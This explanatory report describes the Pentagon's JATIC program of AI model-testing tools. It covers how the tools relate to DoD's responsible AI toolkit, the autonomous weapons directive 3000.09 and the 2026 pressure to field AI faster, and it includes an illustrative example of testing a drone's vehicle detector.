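# JATIC and the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI, assurance and AI testing

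## What is JATIC, and who runs it?

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a US Department of Defense (DoD) program that builds software for testing AI models. Testers can use its tools to check, for example, whether an object detector still finds vehicles in blurred pictures, or whether a set of training images is full of near-copies. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which DoD renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, runs the program. The office's Assessment & Assurance Division manages JATIC, with funding from fiscal year 2023 through 2029, according to the *Checkmaite Documentation* from OpenTeams, the software company that publishes a graphical interface for the tools.

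Companies and research laboratories write most of JATIC's code. They and CDAO have also written most of the public descriptions of JATIC, which are better evidence of what the tools do than of how widely DoD uses them.

Test and evaluation means measuring how a system performs and judging whether that is good enough for its purpose. AI assurance is the wider aim of using argument and evidence to give people justified confidence that an AI system meets its requirements. In the slide deck *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, Elliott (2022), then CDAO's chief of test and evaluation, placed both testing and responsible AI under assurance. Responsible AI is DoD's name for putting its 2020 ethical principles into practice.

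### Why DoD wanted a shared program

Testers can try an AI system in only a fraction of the conditions it will meet, and Elliott noted that the results are hard to generalize. Elliott called DoD's answers from five years earlier "boutique solutions" and said the task for the next two years was to scale across the department.

By February 2024 the office had a report on what DoD programs wanted. The programs were paying for their own test resources but still wanted support from the department, according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*. The office named three problems in those slides:

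- DoD's AI testers lacked experience and knowledge of the field.
- Tools were difficult to scale across DoD's many computing environments, platforms and missions.
- Testers had few tools for operationally realistic conditions, such as the haze or camera shake that a model meets in the field.

Kitware, a computer vision company that builds two of the JATIC tools, describes the second problem similarly. Its *CDAO JATIC* described DoD testing as "quite fragmented", with programs building their own tools and little guarantee that one program's software would work with another's. Both CDAO and Kitware had an interest in arguing for a shared program, and neither estimated how much work was duplicated.

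CDAO also saw a gap between researchers, who had already produced methods for testing AI, and the program offices that buy and field systems, where demand for testing was high but expertise and central investment were limited. JATIC was meant to make existing research code mature enough for those offices to use. CDAO listed eleven tools in 2024, five of which already existed as open-source software.

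### Why JATIC covers only model testing

CDAO divides the testing of AI into four kinds:

- Model testing examines a trained model and its data alone, apart from the hardware, software and people around it.
- Systems integration testing examines the model inside a larger system, including its reliability, compatibility and security.
- Human systems integration testing examines whether the AI helps people to understand a situation, make decisions and carry out their missions.
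- Operational testing puts the complete system through representative missions in realistic conditions, with its intended users and against realistic adversaries.

A detector that does well on stored images can still fail on an aircraft for reasons that model testing would not catch, such as a video link that compresses the picture or an operator who has stopped trusting the alerts.

The office limited JATIC to model testing because tools for testing models apply across many missions and systems, while the later kinds of testing require knowledge of the particular domain. For example, a blur test works in much the same way for a model that finds ships as for one that finds trucks, but testing a sonar operator's workload requires knowing how sonar operators work.

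Within model testing, the program began with image classification, in which a model assigns a label to a whole image, and object detection, in which it draws boxes around objects and labels each one. CDAO gave no separate reason for this choice in the slides, but a likely one is that image tools were already available. Of the four existing tools that Elliott presented in 2022, one explained the outputs of image models, two supported tests on full-motion video, and the fourth, Armory, covered images, video and audio.

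Elliott originally wanted software for "a wide range of AI operational tasks", but progress beyond still images has been slow. The first stable release of Kitware's robustness toolkit, *v1.0.0*, handled only still images, with video planned for later. A preliminary version of another tool, DataEval 1.1.0, added support for tracking several objects at once.

### What the tools do

The table groups the main testing tools by function. It follows CDAO's 2024 list but uses the current name, DataEval, for the tool listed there as ARiA's dataset analysis library.

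| Function | Tool | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality and drift | DataEval | ARiA | Finds duplicates, outliers, bias and shifts in data |
| Data quality and drift | RealLabel | MORSE Corp | Finds likely labeling mistakes |
| Natural robustness | Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Kitware | Simulates sensor and environmental effects on images |
| Natural robustness | rAI Toolbox | MIT | Alters data to test robustness |
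| Adversarial attack | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Supplies attacks and defenses |
| Adversarial attack | Armory | Two Six Technologies | Runs attacks and defenses at scale |
| Explanation of outputs | Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) | Kitware | Maps the image regions that influenced an output |
| Reporting | Gradient | MORSE Corp | Produces PowerPoint test reports from Python |

DataEval analyzes the data before anyone evaluates the model. To find near-duplicates, it turns each image into a list of numbers and groups images whose lists are close together. In the example on its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, DataEval found three pairs of near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Duplicates inflate test scores because a model can do well on an image by having seen almost the same one in training.

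The library also estimates what OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* calls a dataset's irreducible error, the error that no model could avoid on that data. If a requirement allows 2% error and the irreducible error is 5%, more training will not help, and the program needs better data or a different requirement. A separate function reports statistical differences between operational and training data, which would help a tester notice drift, for example after a change of camera.

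NRTK helps test natural robustness, which is how well a model performs under ordinary changes such as haze, blur or a different sensor. It uses physics-based models of how a sensor captures light. PyPI's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)* page describes how it simulates a shaking camera: the tester sets the size of the horizontal and vertical shake, and the software applies a matching blur. The tester then raises the setting step by step and records the point at which the model's performance drops. The first stable release had 27 such alterations.

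How useful that curve is depends on how closely the simulated blur resembles real blur. According to Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2026), NRTK "is not intended to replace operational testing" and is meant to find where a model needs deeper evaluation.

XAITK produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the model's output. A map might show that a detector recognizes trucks partly by the road beneath them. Kitware has been exploring how to use these maps with NRTK to help explain why a model fails when the image degrades.

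Most of these tools are Python libraries, which are little help to testers who do not program. OpenTeams' checkmaite is aimed at these testers. It gives users one interface to several of the tools, so they can run tests with their own model and dataset without learning each library. It also stores the results for comparison across runs. CDAO described a second product, RAVEN, for organizations without a platform for managing AI models. RAVEN bundles open-source software for running tests and tracking their results.

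### How MAITE lets a tester swap parts

Software from many developers does not work together by default. A model may require images in one format while a dataset library supplies them in another, so somebody has to write code to convert them. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation*, such code takes time to write and is often fragile or poorly documented.

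The laboratory's answer is MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), a Python library of common interfaces. It specifies how each part of a test must look from the outside and leaves the inside to the developer. There are five kinds of part:

- A dataset returns single items, each with an input (such as an image), the correct answer and some descriptive data.
- A data loader groups those items into batches.
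- An augmentation takes a batch, alters it and returns it.
- A model takes a batch of inputs and returns predictions.
- A metric compares the predictions with the correct answers.

Any object with the right methods and data types counts as a MAITE model, whoever wrote it. A type checker, a program that reads code without running it, can flag a mismatch before the test starts.

Suppose a tester has measured a detector on clear images and now wants to know how well it works in haze. The tester adds a haze augmentation between the data loader and the model and changes nothing else. To compare a second vendor's detector, the tester writes a thin wrapper that gives it the MAITE interface, then reruns the test. A common interface saves more work as the number of components grows. Five models and four datasets make twenty pairings, each of which could need its own translation code, but a common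 interface requires at most nine wrappers.

Parts are interchangeable only within one task, since a detector returns boxes and a classifier does not. The type checker compares names and types, not meanings, so if class 3 is "truck" in the model and "bus" in the dataset, the code can pass the check and still produce a wrong score. Someone also still has to write the wrappers. The PyPI page for DataEval includes sample code for this, with a step that moves the color dimension of each image array from first to last.

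MAITE was first released in May 2023 as jatic-toolbox and renamed that December, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Changelog* (2025). In March 2024 the developers redesigned the interfaces based on users' experience, which broke code written for earlier versions. Version 0.9.1 came out on December 18, 2025, according to piwheels' *maite* page. Kitware has since updated its XAITK software to work with version 0.9.2, according to the release notes for XAITK's *0.8.1*. A version number below 1.0 conventionally means that the interfaces may change again.

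### From the 2022 vision to the Super Intelligence Office

CDAO was new when JATIC began. DoD had formed it in 2022 from four earlier organizations, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In August of that year, Elliott envisioned JATIC as an interoperable set of software that would support many kinds of models and computing environments. The tools Elliott presented included Armory, which came from a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

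On November 21, 2022, CDAO asked industry for prototypes in image classification and object detection, with registration open until January 3, 2023, as Bennet (2022) reported for the trade site GovConWire. Bennet described language processing, systems integration, human-machine evaluation and performance monitoring as "out-of-scope" issues, but in the same sentence presented them as matters the program hoped to address. The developers of DataEval and NRTK acknowledge CDAO contracts whose numbers differ by one. Both numbers include the figure 23, which is consistent with awards made in fiscal year 2023.

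In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million Phase II contract for one more year of work on XAITK and NRTK. This is one contractor's share, so it gives little idea of the program's total budget. Intelligence Community News' *Greystones secures CDAO AI Talent 2.0 contract* (2024) reports a task order from that September and carries the site's JATIC tag, but the tag is weak evidence that the money went to JATIC.

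In 2025 DoD moved CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary, and some analysts warned the move could bury its AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting principal deputy, told the outlet the move had made AI more prominent and let the office work faster. He was speaking of CDAO as a whole. JATIC is not among the seven "pace-setting projects" that DoD's January 2026 AI strategy assigned to the office.

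JATIC had a modest place on the office's website in 2026. In June the page for CDAO's *AI Assurance* read only "Coming Soon". In July, on its *Analytic Tools* page, the office described JATIC's mission as speeding up model testing for DoD programs, research laboratories, industry and academia. It promised tests of robustness, resilience, explainability and competence, along with reproducible results and easy-to-use tools. The office also listed JATIC as a testing resource in its *Pathway to AI Readiness*. By September CDAO's home page featured the seven projects and two large data and targeting platforms but not JATIC, though a home page rarely lists all of an office's work.

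On November 13, 2026, the department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and moved its website from AI.mil to SI.mil. The department promised that existing programs would continue without interruption, according to the summary of its announcement in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change followed a September executive order that required federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change any existing AI regulation, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

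The new site gives less information than the old one did. Vincent found only two officials on its leadership page, and Pentagon spokespersons gave no updated account of how the office is organized, so it is unclear where the Assessment & Assurance Division now sits. Neither the announcement nor Vincent's article mentions JATIC, so it is also unclear whether SI.mil still lists the program.

The software is a better sign that JATIC is still active. ARiA released DataEval 1.2.1 on November 10, three days before the renaming. Kitware's NRTK was at version 1.1.0 on November 16, and on November 22 PyPI still hosted checkmaite and two companion packages for preparing datasets and models.

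## How does JATIC serve the responsible AI strategy and toolkit?

JATIC can measure some of what projects should examine under DoD's responsible AI policy, such as bias in training data and robustness to haze or attack. The connection is more practical than formal, since the Responsible AI Toolkit, DoD's main guide to carrying out the policy, is voluntary, and CDAO's summary of the toolkit does not mention JATIC.

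### From the ethical principles to the Pathway

DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, give the official wording. Johnson was then CDAO's acting chief of responsible AI. In short, the principles are:

- Responsible: DoD personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
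- Equitable: The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: The relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: Each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: DoD designs AI with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can shut off a system that misbehaves.

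Only the reliability principle mentions testing, and it sets no limit on how many vehicles a detector may miss. CDAO acknowledged the general problem in its July 2022 fact sheet, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation*, which calls the principles a "necessary north star" but "not enough" on their own.

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed in June 2022, was DoD's plan for closing that gap. It has 64 lines of effort, each with an owner in the department, under six tenets such as governance, warfighter trust and requirements validation. According to Johnson and Hanna, Hicks also used it to direct the department to build responsible AI tools. Their examples of software for developers and testers were data bias detection tools, explainability tools and a "T&E Harness" (software that runs tests on a model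 in a standard way).

JATIC fits all three descriptions through DataEval, XAITK and MAITE, but the slides do not mention it by name. Elliott presented JATIC in August 2022, two months after Hicks signed the Pathway, and listed it among CDAO's testing resources, separately from the office's research on responsible AI. The dates do not show whether JATIC grew out of the Pathway or CDAO's testers planned it for their own reasons.

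The resources page of CDAO's responsible AI section, CDAO's *RAI*, later had three links, to the toolkit, "JATIC Tools" and a fact sheet. Kitware, a contractor, goes further and describes helping to "operationalize the DoD's ethical AI principles" as one of JATIC's goals. This shows how a contractor presents the program, but not that any project used the tools for that purpose.

### How the toolkit works

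CDAO announced the toolkit on November 14, 2023, calling it a "key deliverable" of the Pathway (*Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023). The toolkit is a web application that consists mainly of assessment questions and a list of tools that can help answer them. According to its *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, CDAO drew on earlier guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD, and on the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

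The toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own, according to CDAO's home page for it, *Responsible AI Toolkit*. CDAO argues that projects still benefit because the records they create would help in legal and security reviews. These records could also help a weapons project show that it is consistent with the ethical principles, as DoD's directive on autonomous weapons requires.

The assessment goes by the name SHIELD, after the first letters of its six activities. Take a team that is building a vehicle detector:

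1. Set foundations. The team identifies the laws, policies and ethical principles that apply, along with possible harms. It writes the main risks and opportunities down as short "statements of concern", for example that the detector may miss trucks in haze.
2. Hone operationalizations. The team decides how to measure each concern. Here it might choose the share of trucks missed at several levels of haze.
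3. Improve and innovate. The team tries to reduce the problem, perhaps by training the detector on hazy pictures.
4. Evaluate progress. The team measures again and compares the result with its benchmark.
5. Log for traceability. The team checks its documentation, shares what it learned and notes where it lacked a good method.
6. Detect via continuous monitoring. After deployment, the team watches for a drop in performance.

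CDAO labels some of the questions as gates, which a team should address before moving to the next stage. Each project has to choose its own measures and thresholds for these gates. CDAO promised that future versions would offer benchmarks and test metrics for common models and uses.

The choice of threshold often depends on which kind of error matters more. Suppose a set of test images contains 100 vehicles. At one setting, the detector finds 90 of them and raises 60 false alarms. At a stricter setting, it finds 70 and raises 5 false alarms. JATIC can supply these counts, but the better setting depends on the mission. A rescue team looking for stranded vehicles might accept the extra false alarms, while a commander choosing targets might not. In SHIELD, its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, CDAO asks teams to consider the use, the consequences and the people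 affected when they make this choice.

Teams use the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) to judge how serious a risk is. The guide treats risk as a function of likelihood and consequence, and covers social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. It also ranks AI risks in a hierarchy of data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operations. Johnson and Hanna explain that when AI systems are connected, the risk also depends on how much one relies on another. For example, a detector's errors matter more if a second system plans routes using only the detector's output.

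JATIC's results mainly help estimate the likelihood of a failure. If the detector misses 10% of vehicles in clear air and 40% in haze, and the area is hazy a fifth of the time, it will miss about 16% overall. That estimate assumes that the simulated haze resembles real haze and that vehicles are equally common in both conditions. It doesn't measure the consequences of a miss. Only someone who knows the mission can judge those, because a missed truck may spoil a traffic count or leave a convoy exposed.

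The last part of the toolkit is a list of about 70 tools. Most are open-source industry products, which CDAO included as examples without endorsing them. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* says that tools developed or acquired by DoD's responsible AI team or its RAI Working Council would replace many of them. CDAO's introduction to the list does not mention JATIC, although JATIC seems a natural source of replacements. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna still listed integration with test and evaluation tools as future work.

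### Which SHIELD questions JATIC can help answer

JATIC's tools can help answer several of CDAO's questions about data and testing. The table pairs tools with questions by function. CDAO has not endorsed these pairings, and a project team could answer the same questions with other software.

| SHIELD question | JATIC tool that can help | What the team must still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data contain outliers or other irregularities? | DataEval | Whether a person, a sensor or an adversary caused them |
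| Could the labels be wrong? | RealLabel | Why the labelers made mistakes |
| Does the data contain unintended bias? | DataEval | Which meaning of fairness suits the use |
| Has the data gone stale? | DataEval | How often to collect new data |
| Does the model withstand natural changes to its input? | NRTK | Whether the simulation matches field conditions |
| Does the model withstand adversarial attack? | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Armory | Whether it withstands attacks that nobody tried |
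| Can people understand the outputs? | XAITK | Whether the actual users understand them |

The bias row refers to DataEval, which, according to OpenTeams, looks for correlations in a dataset that may lead a model to learn shortcuts. If most of the pictures of trucks show them on paved roads, a detector may learn to look for pavement. A tester could find that pattern without knowing whether the detector's errors would affect some groups of people more than others, which CDAO also asks teams to consider.

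The same part of SHIELD includes many questions outside JATIC's scope, and a team that ran every tool in the table would still have to do most of the work of answering them. CDAO asks whether the team has tested the sensor and the environment as well as the model, and whether the components work together. For swarms, it asks whether the team has tested the devices working together. Other questions concern maintainability, human error and malicious use.

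SHIELD also requires teams to consider whether AI suits the task at all, including whether its advantages outweigh its disadvantages and whether a tool without AI could do the same job. A JATIC test could inform the answer by showing that a detector performs badly, but it could not show that a detector that performs well is worth having.

### What JATIC can show about each principle

JATIC contributes most directly to the reliability principle, through its tests of accuracy, natural robustness and resistance to attack. The principle requires testing within "explicit, well-defined uses", which someone else has to define. For example, a detector that passes tests on pictures taken at noon has not been shown to work at night. The principle also covers safety and security throughout a system's life, including failures of radios, aircraft and operators that tests of the model alone could not reveal.

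Traceability is the next closest match. Checkmaite's stored results and Gradient's reports can help an auditor reconstruct what a team tested and what it found, but not where the training images came from if nobody kept a record. The principle also requires the relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and a detailed report doesn't prove that they do.

JATIC can help a team meet part of the equity principle by finding bias in the data. The team still has to decide which biases matter and what to do about them. Some of this work is mainly technical, such as removing a correlation with weather, but deciding whose mistaken identification would be worse involves a judgment about people.

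CDAO uses an object detector as its example for governability. It recommends tools that estimate a model's competence to make a determination in a given case. Such tools might measure the model's uncertainty or flag an image unlike anything in the training data. CDAO says this addresses only part of the clause about detecting and avoiding unintended consequences. DataEval's check for drift can help with that part. The principle also requires a way to disengage or deactivate the system, which the team has to build and test in the system itself.

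DoD's "responsible" principle is the furthest from anything JATIC measures, because it concerns people's conduct. The toolkit addresses it partly by specifying, for each question, who does the work, who gives final approval, and whom the team must consult or inform. A test result can help the person who approves a system exercise judgment and care, since it is hard to judge a detector without knowing when it fails. But the result does not identify who will answer for a bad strike, or show that the strike was justified.

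A project could not solve this by combining JATIC's scores into a single number for responsible AI. A high score for robustness would then offset the absence of anyone accountable, even though robustness does not make anyone accountable. Jane Pinelis, then CDAO's chief of AI assurance, made a related point in the office's 2022 fact sheet: its various stakeholders "need different assurance levels, arguments, and evidence". A project can get some of the evidence from JATIC, but it has to make the argument itself.

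### The generative AI version and the change of name

On December 11, 2024, CDAO launched a version of the toolkit for generative AI. It turns an earlier DoD memorandum on the risks of such systems into specific assessments and tools for project leaders, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). JATIC is less useful for generative AI because its main tools are for models that analyze images. Testing how a model handles blurred images, for example, is of little use in checking whether a chatbot invents facts.

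The toolkit's name has also changed. In 2025 the web application was called the "Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit", with "reliable" replacing "responsible", according to CDAO's introduction to it. In February 2026 the toolkit's page on Tradewinds, CDAO's site for working with industry, still used "Responsible AI (RAI)". By August that page had the heading "AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit".

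CDAO made three other changes to the Tradewinds page between February and August:

- "Responsible AI best practices" became "AI assurance best practices".
- The office had promised help with "potential risks and ethical considerations", and the last three words disappeared.
- The office stopped calling the toolkit a "Minimum Viable Product", a term for an early version with only the essential features.

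The August page still includes a promise of alignment with the department's AI ethical principles, and its disclaimer still refers to "responsible adoption of AI". Neither version explains the changes. A short introductory page is also weak evidence about the assessment itself, in which CDAO may have kept or changed any number of questions.

Johnson and Hanna had already presented assurance as the main value of responsible AI in 2024, and in a September 2025 keynote Johnson (2025) placed the toolkit under "Operationalizing AI Assurance". The new name suits JATIC well, since JATIC's tools produce evidence about whether a model meets its requirements. It suits the ethical side of the toolkit less well, because a team can assure a system without addressing an ethical concern that nobody wrote into the requirements.

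The older term also remained elsewhere on CDAO's website after DoD's January 2026 AI strategy. In July 2026, the office's guide to AI readiness still had a page titled *Responsible AI*, which referred readers to the Pathway and included a question about whether they were making effective use of the "Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit".

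## What do the weapons directive and testing guidance require, and what can JATIC supply?

DoD's policy on autonomous weapons is binding, unlike the Responsible AI Toolkit, and it requires much more testing than JATIC can do. JATIC can supply evidence about the AI model inside a weapon, but the policy does not mention JATIC or require any program to use its tools.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

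The weapons directive is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow people to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

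The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to some news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The directive also does not cover unarmed drones, so it could apply to a vehicle detector on an armed drone but not to the same detector on a surveillance drone.

For the weapons it covers, the main testing rules are:

- Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, which means checking that they meet their specifications and suit their purpose.
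- Testers must carry out realistic developmental testing, which looks for problems while the design can still change, and then operational testing.
- If the weapon contains AI, the tests must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that developers can quickly reprogram it with new data.
- After the first operational tests, any further change requires appropriate retesting to check that critical safety features still work.
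- The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

The directive sets no pass mark for any of these tests. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The 2012 text required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called this a softer requirement (Scharre, 2023).

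Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and one other under secretary conduct each review. They check in the first review that testing is planned, and in the second that the tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised weapons that protect a base from incoming missiles.

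The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in the context of the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore has little way to check how these rules work in practice and cannot tell whether a review has ever included a JATIC result.

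The directive also requires that AI in these weapons "will be consistent with the DoD AI Ethical Principles" and the Pathway. It gives CDAO five duties:

- Monitor and evaluate the AI and cybersecurity of these weapons, and advise the secretary of defense.
- Help to write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles and the Pathway into practice.
- Set policy on how programs should define requirements for AI systems and make them testable.
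- Issue guidance on testing the AI in these weapons.
- Coordinate with DoD's two main test offices on "developing and using common tools and infrastructure" for testing that AI.

JATIC fits the last duty well, but the directive did not create it. Elliott had presented the program five months before the directive took effect.

### Whether the 2023 text is still in force

The 2023 text is probably still in force in December 2026. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave DoD 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on September 3, and as of early December there was no public report of a new version.

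The directive's status had already caused some confusion. On March 3, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said the department's January AI memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. But later that month the Congressional Research Service still presented the directive's rules as current, and the June order to update the directive would make little sense if DoD had already dropped it.

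Outsiders disagree about what the update should contain. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. That would bring more AI models under the directive's testing rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors a more limited update.

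Some members of Congress worry that a quick rewrite will weaken the rules. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how DoD would limit the risks of a revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. Several proposals would put protections into law:

- A U.S. Senate (2026) bill published by Senator Chris Coons would make versions of the ethical principles law and require a review of autonomous weapons.
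- The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly, would require a senior review before fielding and let operators report unreliable weapons without fear of reprisal.
- A House proposal would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

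The House proposal could matter most for image models, because it would apply even when a person makes the final decision to fire.

### Where JATIC fits in the testing guidance

CDAO has published a framework for each of its four kinds of testing: model, systems integration, human systems integration and operational. It announced them in May 2024 as a way to build trust in AI systems (CDAO, 2024). Programs do not have to follow the frameworks. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page describes each one as "What to Consider in a Test & Evaluation Strategy".

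On the same page, CDAO says that JATIC's products address "testing of models", so the program serves the first framework. But CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines model testing as covering performance "informed by system and mission constraints". Those constraints have to come from outside the program, because JATIC's tools cannot supply them.

The Department of Defense's binding procedures are in its manuals. Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), took effect in December 2024 and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. The manual therefore deals with complete systems, the part of testing that JATIC does not cover, and its statement of purpose does not mention JATIC.

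DoD's developmental test office also has guidance on AI-enabled systems, including a guidebook. Its introduction, in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, does not name JATIC either, but describes the field's methods and tools as "still emerging". A guidebook could recommend JATIC without obliging anyone to use it.

### A worked example: testing a drone's vehicle detector

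The numbers in this example are invented. An armed drone is designed to find and attack military trucks without asking an operator each time. Under the directive, it is an autonomous weapon and needs both senior reviews. Its program office has written requirements for the detector, including a limit of 10 false alarms in 600 images that contain no military trucks. A tester runs the detector on 400 trucks in stored images, first unaltered, then with haze that NRTK adds, and then with a patch that Armory adds to each truck.

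| Test | Trucks found, out of 400 | Required | False alarms in 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 376 (94%) | 90% | 6 |
| Simulated haze | 300 (75%) | 80% | 18 |
| Printed patch | 168 (42%) | 70% | Not measured |

The result on clean images helps show whether the weapon meets the requirement to "function as anticipated", and gives the tester a baseline. With 400 trucks, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the detector passes. That calculation assumes the images are independent, so if DataEval finds that half are near-copies, the real margin is wider.

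In haze, the detector produces more false alarms and more misses, so it fails the requirement for robustness in realistic conditions. The extra false alarms are arguably worse than the extra misses. The directive's guidelines aim to reduce "unintended engagements", which include attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Missing a truck makes the drone less effective, but mistaking a bus for a truck could lead to such an attack. Raising the detector's threshold until it almost never reports a target would not solve the problem, because the directive defines minimizing failure as reducing risk to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives".

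The patch result informs the requirement that AI be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". The detector fails badly, though the test has three limits:

- The software pastes the patch into a stored picture. A real printed patch bends, fades and catches the light.
- The test covers one patch that hides trucks. Another patch might make a bus look like a truck.
- The strongest attacks usually require access to the model's internal workings, which the vendor may not share.

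The third problem is common in DoD, where the organizations that develop AI are often separate from those that test it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) cites this separation as one reason many of the methods researchers have developed are inadequate for DoD programs.

Now suppose the drone has entered service after fixes, and the developer retrains the detector on more hazy pictures. The tester reruns all three tests. The detector does better in haze but worse against the patch. A tester who had repeated only the haze test would have missed the decline. JATIC fits the directive best in retesting, because the rules on changes after operational testing call for automated testing tools "whenever feasible", and a MAITE test is easy to repeat with a new model. If the new algorithm differs enough from the one that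 officials approved, the weapon also needs a new senior review.

Even if the detector had passed every test, much of what the directive requires would remain untested:

- The sensor: whether the drone's own camera and video link deliver pictures as good as the stored ones.
- The operator: whether a trained person understands what the drone is doing and can stop it in time.
- The rules of use: whether the limits on time, area and targets match the commander's intentions and the law of war.
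- The whole weapon: whether the detector, navigation, munition and shutoff work together in flight against an enemy who adapts.

### How an assurance case would use the results

A claims-based assurance case is a structured argument that a system is good enough for its purpose. The team starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each one, and explains why the evidence supports it. For the drone, the main claim might be that it attacks only the targets its commander intends, in the area and weather officials have approved it for. A smaller claim would be that the detector meets its requirements in the haze common in that area.

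The first haze test shows that this smaller claim is false. The team can retrain the detector and test it again, or narrow the claim by limiting the drone to clear weather. To support the narrower claim, the team would have to show that operators can recognize when there is too much haze, that they will respect the limit, and that the drone will break off an attack if haze arrives during the flight. JATIC can't supply any of that evidence, so narrowing the claim moves the work from model testing to the later kinds of testing.

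If the team retrains the detector instead, it still has to defend the assumption that simulated haze resembles real haze. It could fly the drone on a few hazy days and compare the results with the simulation. If the simulation predicted that the detector would find 85% of trucks and the detector finds 84% on the real flights, the team has more reason to trust the simulation at similar haze levels that it didn't fly in. If the detector finds only 65%, the JATIC result should count for little in the argument, however many simulated images the team used.

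### The pressure for speed in 2026

DoD now wants to field AI much faster. Its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe both measures in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* and argue that the department's capacity to evaluate AI has not kept pace.

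Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, though this is unclear. The proposals in Congress therefore matter more in practice, because the board could not waive a testing rule written into law.

The department's case for speed is partly about competition. The January strategy aims for an "AI-first warfighting force", according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"*. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth argues that cheap, mass-produced drones can defeat expensive older weapons, as English longbows defeated French armor at Agincourt. On this view, slow testing also puts troops at a disadvantage, because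 they must fight without the new weapons while they wait.

Kane and Chaudhry accept part of this case. They call the removal of barriers necessary and overdue, but insufficient without more people, policy and infrastructure for evaluation. In May the department increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars, but they say it named no office to carry it out and directed no money to it. They also argue that rushing evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators will avoid a system if nobody knows how it fails.

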